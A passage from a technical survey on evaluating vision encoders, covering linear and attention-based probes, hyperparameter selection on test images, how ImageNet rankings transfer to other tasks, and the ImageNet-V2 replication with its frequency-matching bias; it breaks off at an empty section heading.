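*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed the limits of linear probing. Its method, the masked autoencoder (MAE), hides 75% of an image's patches, gives the encoder only the visible ones, and trains a small second network, the decoder, to reconstruct the missing pixels from the encoder's output. He, Chen and colleagues discarded the decoder after pretraining. A large vision transformer pretrained this way scored 73.5% with a linear probe and 84.9% after fine-tuning. Part of the fine-tuned accuracy comes from the labels alone, since the same architecture reached 82.5% without pretraining.

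The depth of the decoder used in pretraining also affected the two scores differently. Cutting it from eight blocks to one lowered linear-probe accuracy from 73.5% to 65.5%, but fine-tuned accuracy only from 84.9% to 84.8%. He and colleagues attribute this to the last layers of the encoder, which have to specialise in reconstructing pixels when the decoder is shallow. Fine-tuning can adapt those layers to recognition, but a linear probe has to use them as they are.

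They then tried a middle ground between the two protocols, fine-tuning only the last few blocks. Fine-tuning one block out of 24 raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%, and fine-tuning half a block gave 79.1%. MoCo v3, which learns by matching altered copies of an image, scored higher than MAE on the linear probe but lower when at least one block was fine-tuned. With four blocks, MAE led by 2.6 points. He and colleagues conclude that MAE's features are less linearly separable but stronger for a nonlinear classifier.

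That conclusion fits the high usability error that Dubois and colleagues measured for reconstruction methods. But a transformer block of this size has more than 12 million weights, about twelve times as many as the linear classifier, and training on the labels adjusts all of them. The 7.5-point gain therefore reflects both what the features already contained and what the block learned. Adding fewer weights to the probe would separate the two better.

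### Pooling with attention, step by step

Psomas and colleagues observe that a probe on the class token ignores the patch tokens, and that a probe on the average of the patch tokens gives the background as much weight as the object. So their method, efficient probing, keeps the encoder frozen but lets the classifier learn which patches to weight more heavily.

Let X be the table of patch tokens for one image, with D rows (the features) and N columns (the patches). The method trains M vectors u_1, ..., u_M, called queries, with D entries each. For each query, it multiplies u_j with every patch token to get one number per patch, and the softmax function converts these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

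a_j = softmax(Xᵀu_j).

A patch gets a large weight if its token points in a similar direction to the query. The method then averages the patch tokens with these weights and applies a trained table W_j, which has D/M rows:

y_j = W_j X a_j.

Finally, it joins y_1 to y_M into one vector of D entries and passes this vector to a linear classifier. Training adjusts the queries, the tables W_j and the classifier together, with the same cross-entropy loss as a linear probe.

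Earlier attention-based probes had an additional table, W_K, that transformed the patch tokens before the comparison with a query q. Since

(W_K X)ᵀq = Xᵀ(W_Kᵀq),

only the combined vector W_Kᵀq affects the result, and one can learn it directly as u. In the usual design with several queries, each has its own part of W_K, and the same argument holds for each part. A test confirmed the equivalence: with 12 queries, the older design and the new one both reached 75.1% on a base-size MAE encoder, with 1.95 and 1.36 million trained numbers.

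For an encoder with 768 features, the default version with 32 queries trains 24,576 parameters for the queries, 589,824 for the matrices W_j and 769,000 for the classifier. The total is 1.38 million, less than twice as many as a linear probe trains.

### Which encoders gain most

Psomas and colleagues ran both probes on ImageNet for 90 epochs. The table gives a selection of their results in percent.

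| Encoder | What pretraining optimises | Linear | Attention | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | Removing noise from images | 32.7 | 57.0 | 24.3 |
| MAE ViT-S/16 | Reconstructing hidden patches | 47.4 | 64.6 | 17.2 |
| SimMIM ViT-B/16 | Reconstructing hidden patches | 51.5 | 65.1 | 13.6 |
| MAE ViT-B/16 | Reconstructing hidden patches | 67.7 | 75.6 | 7.9 |
| MAE ViT-L/16 | Reconstructing hidden patches | 76.0 | 79.3 | 3.3 |
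| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | Matching images to captions | 84.1 | 86.1 | 2.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Matching images to captions | 82.3 | 83.4 | 1.1 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | Matching altered copies of an image | 77.3 | 77.8 | 0.5 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | Matching altered copies, plus hidden patches | 86.6 | 87.1 | 0.5 |

Encoders whose pretraining works on individual patches gain the most. A reconstruction task doesn't train the encoder to collect the object's identity in one place, so that information stays spread over the patch tokens. DINO and CLIP train a vector for the whole image directly, and a linear probe on that vector can already use most of the useful information in the patches.

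SigLIP's gain is at least partly due to a different cause. During pretraining, SigLIP combines its patch features with its own attention layer. The linear probe in the comparison bypasses that layer and uses the plain average of the patch features, which SigLIP wasn't trained to make useful. The attention-based probe replaces the bypassed layer with a new one.

Some rankings change as a result. DINOv3 ViT-L/16 leads SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 by 1.4 points under the linear probe (86.6% to 85.2%) but by only 0.1 under the attention-based probe (87.1% to 87.0%). CAPI, which predicts hidden patches in feature space, trails CLIP by 0.8 points under the linear probe and leads it by 0.2 under the attention-based one. Sampling error could explain the margins under the attention-based probe but not those under the linear probe, so both pairs can fairly be described as about equal under the attention-based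 probe. Published linear-probe scores for DINO differ by more than the 0.5 points it gains from the attention-based probe. It reaches 77.8% here with that probe, which is below its original linear-probe score of 78.2%.

### Does such a probe still measure the features?

The attention-based probe is a more powerful classifier than a linear probe on the average patch token, which it includes as a special case. If every query is zero, all patches get equal weight and the output is a linear function of their average. In terms of V-information, the set V of permitted classifiers is larger, so the usable information cannot fall, and we should expect some gain from any encoder. A gain of 8 or 24 points could reflect what the patch tokens contain or what the probe learns from the 1.28 million labels.

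The advantage over the linear probe comes from the form of the classifier, which can weight patches differently in each image, and not from the number of trained parameters. Psomas and colleagues built a reduced version with 48 queries and a pooled vector one eighth as long. On the base-size MAE encoder, it scored 70.3% with about 200,000 parameters, while the linear probe scored 67.7% with almost four times as many. An even simpler method uses one query and no tables W_j, which adds fewer than 800 parameters to the linear classifier. It reached 71.7%, compared with 66.7% for a linear probe on the plain average.

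The probe's advantage over the linear probe on MAE was larger when fewer labels were available. With 5% of the training images, it scored 60.9% and the linear probe 49.6%, a gap of 11.3 points, compared with 7.9 points when all the images were used. If the probe succeeded mainly by fitting its own parameters to the labels, the gap should have shrunk with fewer labels.

Psomas and colleagues also replaced each query's attention weights with equal weights, one query at a time, and recorded how far accuracy fell. It fell most for queries whose weights were concentrated on the labelled object, so the probe does not seem to rely on backgrounds such as water behind a fish.

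Another experiment allows a rough estimate of how much the labels contribute. Psomas and colleagues took the probe's pooled vectors, before the final classifier, and used them to label ImageNet images by their nearest neighbours. The base-size MAE encoder scored 46.1% without a probe and 70.5% with a probe trained on ImageNet's labels. Probes trained only on other datasets also raised the score, to 58.2% with Food-101, a collection of photographs of dishes, and to 51.7% with a dataset of car models. Learning to pick out patches for one task thus helps with another, which suggests that the probe finds structure already present in the tokens. The 12-point gap between Food-101 and ImageNet depends on having the right labels or images.

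Part of the gain may come from how training went rather than from either of these. When Psomas and colleagues added a trained table W to the probe on the average patch token, its accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.0%. Two linear steps in a row are still one linear step, so the probe with W can express nothing that the first cannot, and the 1.3 points must come from training. The linear baseline evidently had not reached its best possible score under this recipe, with its fixed learning rate of 0.1, so the gains might be smaller against a better-tuned baseline.

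The encoder is frozen, so the attention-based score still measures its outputs, but the probe uses a different set of outputs and is more powerful than a linear one. On the sixth of MAE's 12 blocks, the linear probe scored 45.8% and the attention-based probe 69.6%. On the tenth, the attention-based probe reached 75.9%, slightly more than at the end of the network. The middle of this encoder therefore contains a lot of class information that the linear probe misses. Running the attention-based probe on an encoder with random weights would provide the missing baseline, as the same test did for linear probes in the previous section.

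### Choosing settings on the test images

Good features can score badly with a poor learning rate, so most researchers try several and report the best result. *DINOv2* (2023), which introduced the encoder family of that name, describes an influential version of this search. It trains 52 probes, combining 13 learning rates with the choice of one layer's output or four, and the choice of whether to append the average patch token to the class token. The paper reports the highest accuracy on the validation set "as is common practice". This search selects the feature vector as well as the learning rate, so a DINOv2-style score may come from a classifier with several times as many inputs as one trained on the class token alone. *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data* deliberately uses only the last layer's class token and tries nine learning rates.

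Picking the best of many probes raises the reported accuracy in two ways. It rules out unsuitable settings, and that gain would carry over to new photographs. It also favours probes that scored well on these 50,000 images by chance. This second gain would disappear on new photographs, and its size depends on how many probes are compared and how much their scores vary by chance.

The number of epochs can also be a setting of this kind. The benchmark that accompanies *Attention, Please!* now covers 37 encoders. Its rules fix the learning rate and require contributors to choose between class token and average patch by looking at the architecture, "never by keeping the higher number". But each entry is the best of 90 epochs, as measured on the validation set. According to *Efficient Probing heads*, the training code at first saved only the latest classifier, whose accuracy could be lower than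 the one on the leaderboard. The group later repeated the training for 12 encoders that peak early and saved the best epoch. All 12 peaks lie between epochs 6 and 15. For DINOv3 ViT-7B/16, the top entry on the page with 88.36%, the best was epoch 6.

For the other 25 encoders, the classifier on the page is the one from the end of the run. The classifier for CAPI scores 82.43%, compared with 83.6% in the paper, and the one for the base-size MAE encoder scores 75.35%, compared with 75.6%. These differences suggest that choosing the epoch can raise the score by anything from a few tenths of a point to more than a point, depending on the encoder, but they are only a rough guide because the runs may differ in other ways.

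Wu and colleagues searched more widely, trying 33 learning rates over 60 epochs for each probe and keeping the combination with the highest validation accuracy out of 1,980. The baseline's class-token probe was best at epoch 54 and the new model's at epoch 17. This inflates the absolute scores, because the same images are used to choose the best combination and to report its accuracy. Both models went through the same search, so much of the inflation cancels in the comparison, and lucky selection could not produce a difference of 9.4 points. The number of learning rates also seems to have mattered little. On the same stored features, a search with only 27 of them gave 60.05% and 70.08% for the average patch token at block 20, and the full search gave 60.03% and 70.11%.

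The alternative is to set aside some training images for these decisions. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, a study of image encoders for language models, for a probe trained on 50 images per class. They hold out 10% of those images to choose among three strengths of regularisation, then retrain on all 50,000 and test on the validation set. Because the test images aren't used to choose the settings, the score can't benefit from settings that happen to suit those images.

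The same paper also shows why one should not compare scores across recipes. A MetaCLIP encoder, trained to match images to captions, scores 73.0% with the small probe. A version with slightly less pretraining scores 80.4% with a second probe, which follows *DINOv2* and trains on all of ImageNet's labels. The 7.4-point gap is probably mainly due to the second probe having about 25 times as many labels, though selection on the validation set may contribute a little. For comparison, when Psomas and colleagues reduce the training set of the linear probe on MAE to 10%, its accuracy falls by 11.8 points.

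In 2019, Kolesnikov and colleagues had already held out 50,000 random training images for nearly all their experiments and used the official validation set only to compare their results with the literature. This leaves about 4% of the labels out of training, but retraining at the end can include them. If the encoder saw the held-out images during pretraining, they are suitable for choosing settings but not for the final score, because probes make fewer errors on such images than on new ones, as Dubois and colleagues found with DINO.

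## Whether linear-probe rankings carry over to other tasks

Researchers often use ImageNet scores to choose an encoder for another task, such as identifying birds or estimating distances. This only works if encoders rank in roughly the same order on both tasks.

### Comparing rankings across protocols and datasets

Marks and colleagues tested whether linear-probe rankings carry over to other tasks, using 26 published self-supervised encoders pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Seventeen are ResNet-50s and nine are base-size vision transformers (ViT-B/16). The study appeared in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2025, but the pretraining methods date from 2016 to 2023, so it doesn't cover DINOv3 or other recent encoders.

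The researchers scored every encoder on ImageNet with a linear probe, with a vote among the 20 nearest neighbours, and by fine-tuning on 100%, 10% and 1% of the labelled images. They call these scores in-domain because the encoders were pretrained on ImageNet. The out-of-domain scores come from linear probes, nearest neighbours and full fine-tuning on eleven other datasets. Six of these contain photographs with other sets of classes: Pascal VOC and Caltech-256 (mostly everyday objects), CUB (bird species), and three versions of iNaturalist (living things, sorted by family, genus or species). The other five come from ImageNet-D, which takes its classes from ImageNet but contains clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches.

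Because probing recipes differ so much between papers, Marks and colleagues retrained all the classifiers with one set of typical settings. They trained the linear probes on normalised features for 100 epochs, with a base learning rate of 0.1.

To compare two protocols, they used Spearman's rank correlation. One ranks the n encoders by each score and takes the difference d_i between the two ranks of encoder i. If there are no ties, the correlation is

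r = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation r is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With 26 encoders, r = 0.85 means that an encoder's two ranks typically differ by about four places, and r = 0.62 means about six and a half. Because r depends only on the order, it is unaffected if every encoder scores lower on birds than on everyday objects.

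Of the five ImageNet scores, the linear probe best predicted out-of-domain rankings, with an average correlation of 0.85 across datasets and protocols. Nearest neighbours followed at 0.84. The two are practically interchangeable here, since their rankings on ImageNet itself correlated at 0.99.

Accuracy after full fine-tuning on ImageNet was a worse predictor of performance on other datasets. On datasets with new categories, it correlated at 0.62 with nearest-neighbour accuracy, compared with 0.95 for the linear probe. Both probes also predicted fine-tuned accuracy on other datasets better than it did (its correlations were 0.73 for new categories and 0.61 for new styles). The best predictor of out-of-domain fine-tuned accuracy was accuracy after fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet's labels. Marks and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the other datasets are small, so fine-tuning on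 them takes about as few steps as fine-tuning on a fraction of ImageNet. For example, two ResNet-50s, SimSiam and Barlow Twins, reach 74.3% and 74.2% after full fine-tuning on ImageNet, but 26.4% and 61.2% after fine-tuning on CUB's birds.

### Where the prediction weakened

Under every protocol, correlations were clearly lower for changes of style than for changes of category. Whether the new categories were broad or narrow made no notable difference.

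Individual encoders can still depart far from the general pattern. BEiT v2, which learns by predicting codes for hidden patches, and DINO's vision transformer score similarly with a linear probe on ImageNet, at 78.2% and 77.6%. On CUB, the same kind of probe gives BEiT v2 52.9% and DINO 79.2%, according to Marks and colleagues' full results. After fine-tuning on CUB, BEiT v2 is slightly ahead, at 84.7% to 83.2%. Its weights are thus a good starting point for learning about birds, even though its frozen features do not separate the species well.

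An encoder's rank also does not show how accurate it will be. With a linear probe, DINO's ResNet-50 scores 73.3% on ImageNet, 82.8% on Pascal VOC and 53.0% on CUB. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend using in-domain scores to predict how methods will rank, but not to predict their absolute performance. They also note that their study covers only classification, and that it divides datasets into in-domain and out-of-domain without measuring how much each differs from ImageNet.

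### What normalisation changed

The correlations above depend on normalised features. For the linear probe, Marks and colleagues used batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its mean and spread over the current training batch. The table shows the effect of batch normalisation on ImageNet accuracy (%).

| Encoder | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| MaskFeat ViT-B/16 | 3.7 | 51.7 |
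| SimSiam ResNet-50 | 38.1 | 69.2 |
| MAE ViT-B/16 | 58.7 | 66.7 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 76.7 | 77.6 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 74.4 | 73.3 |

With batch normalisation of the features, SimSiam moves from 22nd place to 14th, and its accuracy on clip art rises from 1.0% to 63.9%. Batch normalisation, like any rescaling of the features, affects training without changing what a linear classifier can express. The classifier on SimSiam's unnormalised features evidently made little progress in 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. A ranking of the encoders without normalisation would therefore partly reflect the scale of their features.

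Fine-tuning can suffer from the same problem, because it is usually done without normalisation. With 1% of ImageNet's labels, SimSiam scores 8.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 40.2% with batch normalisation before the classifier. Marks and colleagues find that the effect fades when training is long enough for the weights to adjust. The effect may also explain SimSiam's poor result on CUB, which is a small dataset.

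### Method families and backbones

The gap between probing and fine-tuning is large for masked autoencoders. Marks and colleagues argue that the backbone (the encoder's architecture) explains most of the difference in this gap between generative methods, which reconstruct hidden parts of an image, and discriminative methods, which learn to match or tell apart images. Many researchers had attributed the gap to the pretraining method, thinking that generative methods produce strong but nonlinear features and discriminative methods produce linearly separable ones.

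As evidence, they fit a line to the linear-probe and fine-tuned accuracies of all 26 encoders. Every vision transformer lies above the line, meaning its fine-tuned accuracy is higher than the line predicts from its probe accuracy. DINO and MoCo v3, both discriminative methods, fall below the line with a ResNet-50 and above it with a vision transformer. Large gaps between probe and fine-tuned accuracy also occur outside generative methods. PIRL, an early contrastive method on a ResNet-50, scores 58.7% with the probe and 73.8% after fine-tuning.

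But the backbone can't explain why MAE's probe score is 11 points below DINO's on the same ViT-B/16, while its fine-tuned accuracy is only 2 points lower. The study also includes no generative method on a ResNet-50, and only two methods on both backbones. It does show that comparing a masked vision transformer with a contrastive ResNet mixes the effect of the method with that of the backbone, though it leaves more doubt than the paper's summary suggests about how much of the remaining difference comes from the method.

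### Encoders that feed a language model

One important use of image encoders is to give language models vision. The encoder turns a picture into a sequence of vectors, a trained layer converts them into inputs for the language model, and the model answers questions about the picture. In November 2026, Brown and colleagues reported how an encoder's ImageNet score relates to the quality of those answers.

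They pretrained a MetaCLIP encoder on images and captions and kept copies from after 2, 4, 8 and 13 epochs. Each copy then went through the same multimodal training, together with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model that started from random weights. After further training the models on instructions, they tested them on 16 question-answering benchmarks. The table shows the encoder's linear-probe accuracy before multimodal training and the finished model's question-answering accuracy, both in percent.

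| Encoder pretraining | ImageNet linear probe | All questions | Questions on text and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 43.5 | 37.2 |
| 2 epochs | 80.4 | 43.2 | 36.6 |
| 4 epochs | 80.6 | 42.2 | 36.2 |
| 8 epochs | 82.0 | 42.7 | 35.6 |
| 13 epochs | 84.4 | 41.6 | 35.0 |

The probe score rises by 4 points, which would be a large improvement in a paper on encoders, but the answers do not improve. It is less certain that they get worse, because the overall decline is 1.6 points and not steady, and Brown and colleagues treat scores within one point of the best as comparable. An encoder that started from random weights and learned only during multimodal training did as well as any of the pretrained ones. Scores on the test can still reflect differences in vision, since a model trained on text alone and shown blank images scored 28.0%.

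The results were even less favourable for the probe when Brown and colleagues compared pretraining methods. They pretrained the same architecture with four objectives, using the same amount of computation for each, and evaluated the models with their smaller probe, trained on 50 images per class.

| Pretraining method | ImageNet linear probe | All questions | Vision-centric questions |
|---|---|---|---|
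| MetaCLIP (matching images to captions) | 73.0 | 47.5 | 50.2 |
| Cap (writing captions) | 72.0 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| CapPa (writing captions, partly in parallel) | 69.6 | 47.2 | 50.1 |
| WebSSL (self-supervised, without captions) | 61.5 | 49.3 | 55.5 |

WebSSL has the lowest probe score by a wide margin and the highest accuracy on questions. It also beat MetaCLIP, 48.1% to 46.5%, with a larger language model of 4 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the first two columns of numbers is −0.4, although with four encoders, swapping two ranks can change it a lot. Part of WebSSL's low score may be due to the probe, which uses the average of the patch tokens and not the class token that WebSSL also trains.

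The ImageNet score probably fails here for two reasons. First, multimodal training updates the encoder's weights, so the probe measures the encoder only as it was before that training. Keeping MetaCLIP frozen lowered its accuracy on questions from 47.5% to 45.5%. Brown and colleagues froze only this encoder, so the study doesn't show whether the probe would correctly rank frozen encoders. Second, the questions require skills that ImageNet's classes do not, such as reading text and charts. All four pretrained encoders did worse on text and charts than the encoder trained from scratch.

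### Tasks that need spatial detail

Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet measures how well an encoder's features distinguish a chair from a table, but not how well they represent the chair's distance. In *Probing the Mid-level Vision Capabilities of Self-Supervised Learning*, Chen, Marks and Cheng (2024) tested 22 of the 26 combinations of method and backbone from the study by Marks and colleagues on eight tasks that do not involve naming anything. The tasks were separating objects from the background (one task), estimating depth and surface orientation for single objects and whole scenes (four), finding the same point in two views of an object or a scene (two), and judging which of two images is more similar to a third (one).

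Chen and colleagues kept the encoders frozen throughout. For segmentation, depth and surface direction, they trained a nonlinear decoder on features from four layers of the network. For the remaining tasks, they used the features directly, without training.

ImageNet linear-probe accuracy was positively related to performance on these tasks overall, but the strength of the relationship varied. For separating objects from the background, a linear fit on ImageNet accuracy explained 70% of the variance between encoders (R² = 0.70, a correlation of 0.84). The relationship was also strong for image similarity, but notably weaker for tasks such as estimating which way surfaces in a scene face. Its strength also depends on the readout. For segmentation, the supplement to *Probing the Mid-level Vision Capabilities of Self-Supervised Learning* gives an R² of 0.57 with a linear readout and 0.46 with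 a method that needs no training.

The next table combines the normalised ImageNet probe scores from Marks and colleagues with results from Chen and colleagues for four ViT-B/16 encoders. All numbers are percentages, and higher is better.

| Encoder | ImageNet probe | Objects from background | Scene depth | Scene surface direction | Matching points in a scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iBOT | 78.9 | 75.7 | 81.3 | 52.0 | 20.0 |
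| DINO | 77.6 | 74.0 | 79.4 | 48.4 | 24.4 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.3 | 72.5 | 80.1 | 49.6 | 25.0 |
| MaskFeat | 51.7 | 70.3 | 80.4 | 53.6 | 27.9 |

The models rank in the same order for separating objects from the background as they do on ImageNet, but in exactly the reverse order for matching points between two views of a scene. MaskFeat is 26 points behind DINO on ImageNet but ahead of it on all three geometric tasks in the table. Chen and colleagues attribute MaskFeat's strength in geometry to what it predicts during pretraining, a summary of the edge directions in each hidden patch. MAE, which is trained similarly but predicts raw pixels, did poorly on most of the eight tasks.

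Among recent contrastive methods, ImageNet accuracy rose by more than 10 points from the weakest to the strongest, while accuracy on the geometry tasks, depth and surface direction, fell. The positive trend across all 22 encoders is probably due largely to Jigsaw and RotNet, two early methods that do poorly on almost every task. ImageNet and geometry scores can still improve together, as DINOv2, which was pretrained on much more data than the 22 encoders, did best on both.

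### What a lead of half a point predicts

The ImageNet probe predicts well how very different encoders will rank when a simple classifier uses their frozen features to recognise other kinds of objects, plants or animals. It is less reliable for drawings and other changes of style. For fine-tuning on a small dataset, a trial run on 10% of ImageNet's labels predicts rankings better than the probe does. There is little evidence for relying on the probe when encoders will be used to estimate geometry or supply a language model with vision, so they need to be tested directly on those tasks.

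Even for other object-recognition tasks, the correlations provide little evidence about how encoders with similar scores will rank. The 26 encoders in the main study range from 32.5% to 78.9% on ImageNet, and most of the comparisons behind a rank correlation are between encoders that are far apart. Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking of 26 only lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9993, so the correlation can be high even when many neighbours are in the wrong order.

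In the results published by Marks and colleagues, twelve pairs of encoders differ by at most half a point on the ImageNet probe. Comparing the linear-probe accuracies of each pair on the eleven other datasets gives 132 comparisons, four of them ties. The encoder that was ahead on ImageNet was also ahead in 87 of the other 128 (68%), compared with the 50% expected by chance. This figure is rough because the pairs overlap, and six of the twelve come from just four ResNet-50s. The encoder ahead on ImageNet was also ahead in 11 of the 12 pairs on CUB, but in only 6 of 12 on Pascal VOC and on quick drawings.

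Differences between encoders are often much larger on the other datasets than on ImageNet. Of two vision transformers, iBOT leads MILAN by 0.1 points on ImageNet and 3.4 on birds, but trails it by 5.9 on sketches. The four ResNet-50s lie within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet, which is probably within sampling error, but their accuracies on birds range from 52.9% to 60.4%. Someone choosing among encoders this close would learn more from testing them on a small labelled sample of the images they want to classify than from comparing their ImageNet accuracies.

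## ImageNet-V2 and the 12-point drop

Accuracy can fall sharply on new photographs even when the task and the classes stay the same. Recht and colleagues created ImageNet-V2 by repeating the original ImageNet collection process, and tested dozens of published classifiers on it. Top-1 accuracy was on average 11.8 points lower than on the original validation set.

The drop has three main possible explanations. Researchers may have tuned their models to the old images for so long that the old scores are too high. Noise in the new collection procedure may have made the new images harder. Or the new images may more often show several objects from ImageNet's classes, while only one of them counts as correct in top-1 accuracy.

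### Rebuilding the test set

Recht and colleagues replicated ImageNet's validation set rather than its training set, partly because nearly all validation images come from a single source, the photo-sharing site Flickr. They searched Flickr for the names and synonyms of each class, at first only among photographs from the year after July 11, 2012, by which time ImageNet's images had been collected. Older photographs might have duplicated ImageNet's, and ImageNet's creators might already have taken the good ones. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might rely on a network trained on ImageNet and favour images that such networks recognise. If a class had too few usable images, they widened the search, for example to a second year or to translated names. The searches produced 208,145 candidate images.

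Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw grids of 48 images with the definition of one class, and selected every image that showed it. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is the image's selection frequency. Each grid also contained some images from the old validation set, so Recht and colleagues could measure that set with the same workers. Its average selection frequency was 0.71.

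They used these frequencies to make the new set as difficult as the old one. For each class, they sorted the measured validation images into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the validation images of goldfish had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images would come from that bin. They matched each class separately because selection frequencies vary a lot between classes. Nearly all workers selected the typical picture of an African elephant, but many confused "nail", the metal fastener, with fingernails.

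Finally, Recht and colleagues reviewed every image themselves and replaced wrong ones and near-duplicates over 33 rounds. This review can't have caused the drop, since it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the new set by about 4 points.

The result is the matched-frequency version, which most papers mean by ImageNet-V2. Recht and colleagues also drew two other versions from the same candidates.

| Version | Ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) |
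|---|---|---|---|
| Matched frequency | Same spread of frequencies as the validation set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Threshold 0.7 | Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Top images | Highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of filter alone changes the average accuracy by 14 points, even though Recht and colleagues checked the labels of all three versions. The accuracies of the convolutional networks they tested span about the same range, if AlexNet and a few networks of similar accuracy are left out. The first row is odd because the matched version should have been slightly easier than the validation set, whose selection frequency averaged 0.71.

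### Splitting the drop into three parts

Let A_old and A_new be a model's measured accuracies on the two test sets, and let P_old and P_new be the accuracies it would have on an unlimited supply of new images of each kind. Then

A_old − A_new = (A_old − P_old) + (P_old − P_new) + (P_new − A_new).

The first term is the adaptivity gap, which is large if researchers chose architectures and settings that happen to suit the 50,000 validation images. The second is the distribution gap, which is positive if the new kind of image is harder for the model. The third is only sampling error, because nobody had tuned a model on the new images. It is far too small to explain the drop.

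The other two terms are impossible to separate with one model, but a series of models provides some evidence. Across the models, the accuracies in percent lie close to the line

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2,

with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 1.19 for the slope and −26.0 to −17.8 for the constant. The line takes a model with 60% on the validation set to 46.4% on ImageNet-V2, and a model with 80% to 68.6%. The drop thus shrinks from 13.6 to 11.4 points as models improve.

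Overfitting to the validation set should produce the opposite pattern. Later models build on many earlier choices that worked well on those images, so they have had more opportunity to adapt to them. If this adaptation explained part of their progress, each extra point on the validation set would bring less than a point on new images (a slope below 1). Models that ranked high because of heavy tuning would also fall behind others on the new set. But the rankings hardly changed. AlexNet was 64th on both sets and ResNet-152 was 21st on both. The top model on the validation set came third on the new images and the fourth came first, both with 72.2% accuracy.

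This evidence can't rule out that tuning raised every model's validation accuracy by the same amount, because that form of overfitting would leave the slope and the rankings unchanged. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a proper test probably needs unused images from the original collection.

They did partly test whether models had adapted to the validation images. They drew five sets of 50,000 images from the training set and trained a ResNet-50 five times, each time replacing one set with the validation images. Top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the label is among the five highest-scoring classes, was about 92.6% on each of the five held-out sets, compared with 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on ImageNet-V2. If models had adapted much to the validation images in particular, accuracy on the held-out sets should have been lower. The test is less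 informative about adaptation to ImageNet as a whole, because researchers also choose settings that work well on the training images.

### Harder images also produce a slope above 1

The slope is weaker evidence than it first appears, because harder images can push it above 1 without any help from better models. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model of how this works, which they offer as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty t, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the accuracy is

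Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

The inverse function Φ⁻¹ converts each accuracy to a probit scale, where 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. If a new test set has a higher average difficulty but the same spread, every classifier falls by the same distance on this scale. The fall in percentage points is largest for classifiers in the middle of the range and shrinks towards 100%. The probit scale also fits the data better than the straight line does, across accuracies from 21% to 83%.

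AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, a drop of 0.31 on the probit scale. The same probit drop would take the best model in the study from 82.9% to 73.7%, a loss of 9.2 points compared with AlexNet's 12.5. A line through the two models would then have a slope of about 1.12, even though the increase in difficulty was the same for both. The best model actually scored 72.2%, 1.5 points below this prediction, and sampling error could account for most of that gap. The rankings and the slope therefore rule out the idea that later progress was mostly overfitting, but later models could still have overfitted by a point or two more than AlexNet.

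### How noise in the selection frequencies biases the matching

Recht and colleagues suspected that their new images were slightly harder, despite the matching. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the matching itself was a reason. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select an image, and matching on that estimate introduces a bias.

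They explain it with an analogy to two piles of coins. Coins in the first pile always land on heads, and coins in the second are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed on heads each time, because they match the first pile. The kept coins are still fair, but only new flips would show it. In the same way, a mediocre Flickr photograph that happened to be rated by ten generous workers looks as good as a typical validation image. The reverse error also occurs, but the errors don't cancel, because there are more mediocre photographs among the raw candidates than in the validation set, which had already been filtered.

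A toy model from the same paper shows how large the effect can be. Let s now stand for an image's true selection frequency. Suppose that the raw candidates follow the Beta(2, 2) distribution, with density 6s(1 − s) and a mean of 0.5, and that the validation images follow Beta(3, 2), with density 12s²(1 − s) and a mean of 0.6. To make the candidates resemble the validation set, one should accept each of them with a probability proportional to the ratio of the two densities, which is 2s. But s is unknown. One only knows that k out of ten workers selected the image, and the corresponding ratio for k is (k + 2)/7. For an image with true frequency s, k is 10s on average, so the average weight is

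(10s + 2)/7 = (10/14) × 2s + (4/14) × 1.

The first part is the correct weight. The second is the same for all images, so it accepts them regardless of quality. As a result, 10/14 of the new test set (71%) follows the intended distribution and 4/14 (29%) follows the raw pool. The average true frequency is 0.57 instead of 0.6. Yet the ten judgments behind the selection average exactly 0.6 for the accepted images, because that is what the matching ensures. With n workers and raw candidates that follow Beta(α, β), the share from the raw pool is

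(α + β) / (n + α + β),

so it would fall to 9% with 40 workers and disappear only with infinitely many.

Engstrom and colleagues then measured the selection frequencies again. They showed all of ImageNet-V2 and part of the validation set to 40 new workers per image, with both kinds of image mixed in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the validation images and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. ImageNet-V2 had been 2 points ahead in the first measurement and was now 4.5 points behind. Both averages were higher than before, probably because they only admitted workers with a good record. Since the workers didn't know which set an image came from, this should have affected the two sets about equally.

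The bias also appears in the original data, so the change of workers can't explain it. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five judgments per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected from noisier estimates. They also matched on five judgments and set the rest aside. The five judgments used for matching overstated the average selection frequency by 2 to 3 points compared with the rest.

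### How much of the drop the bias explains

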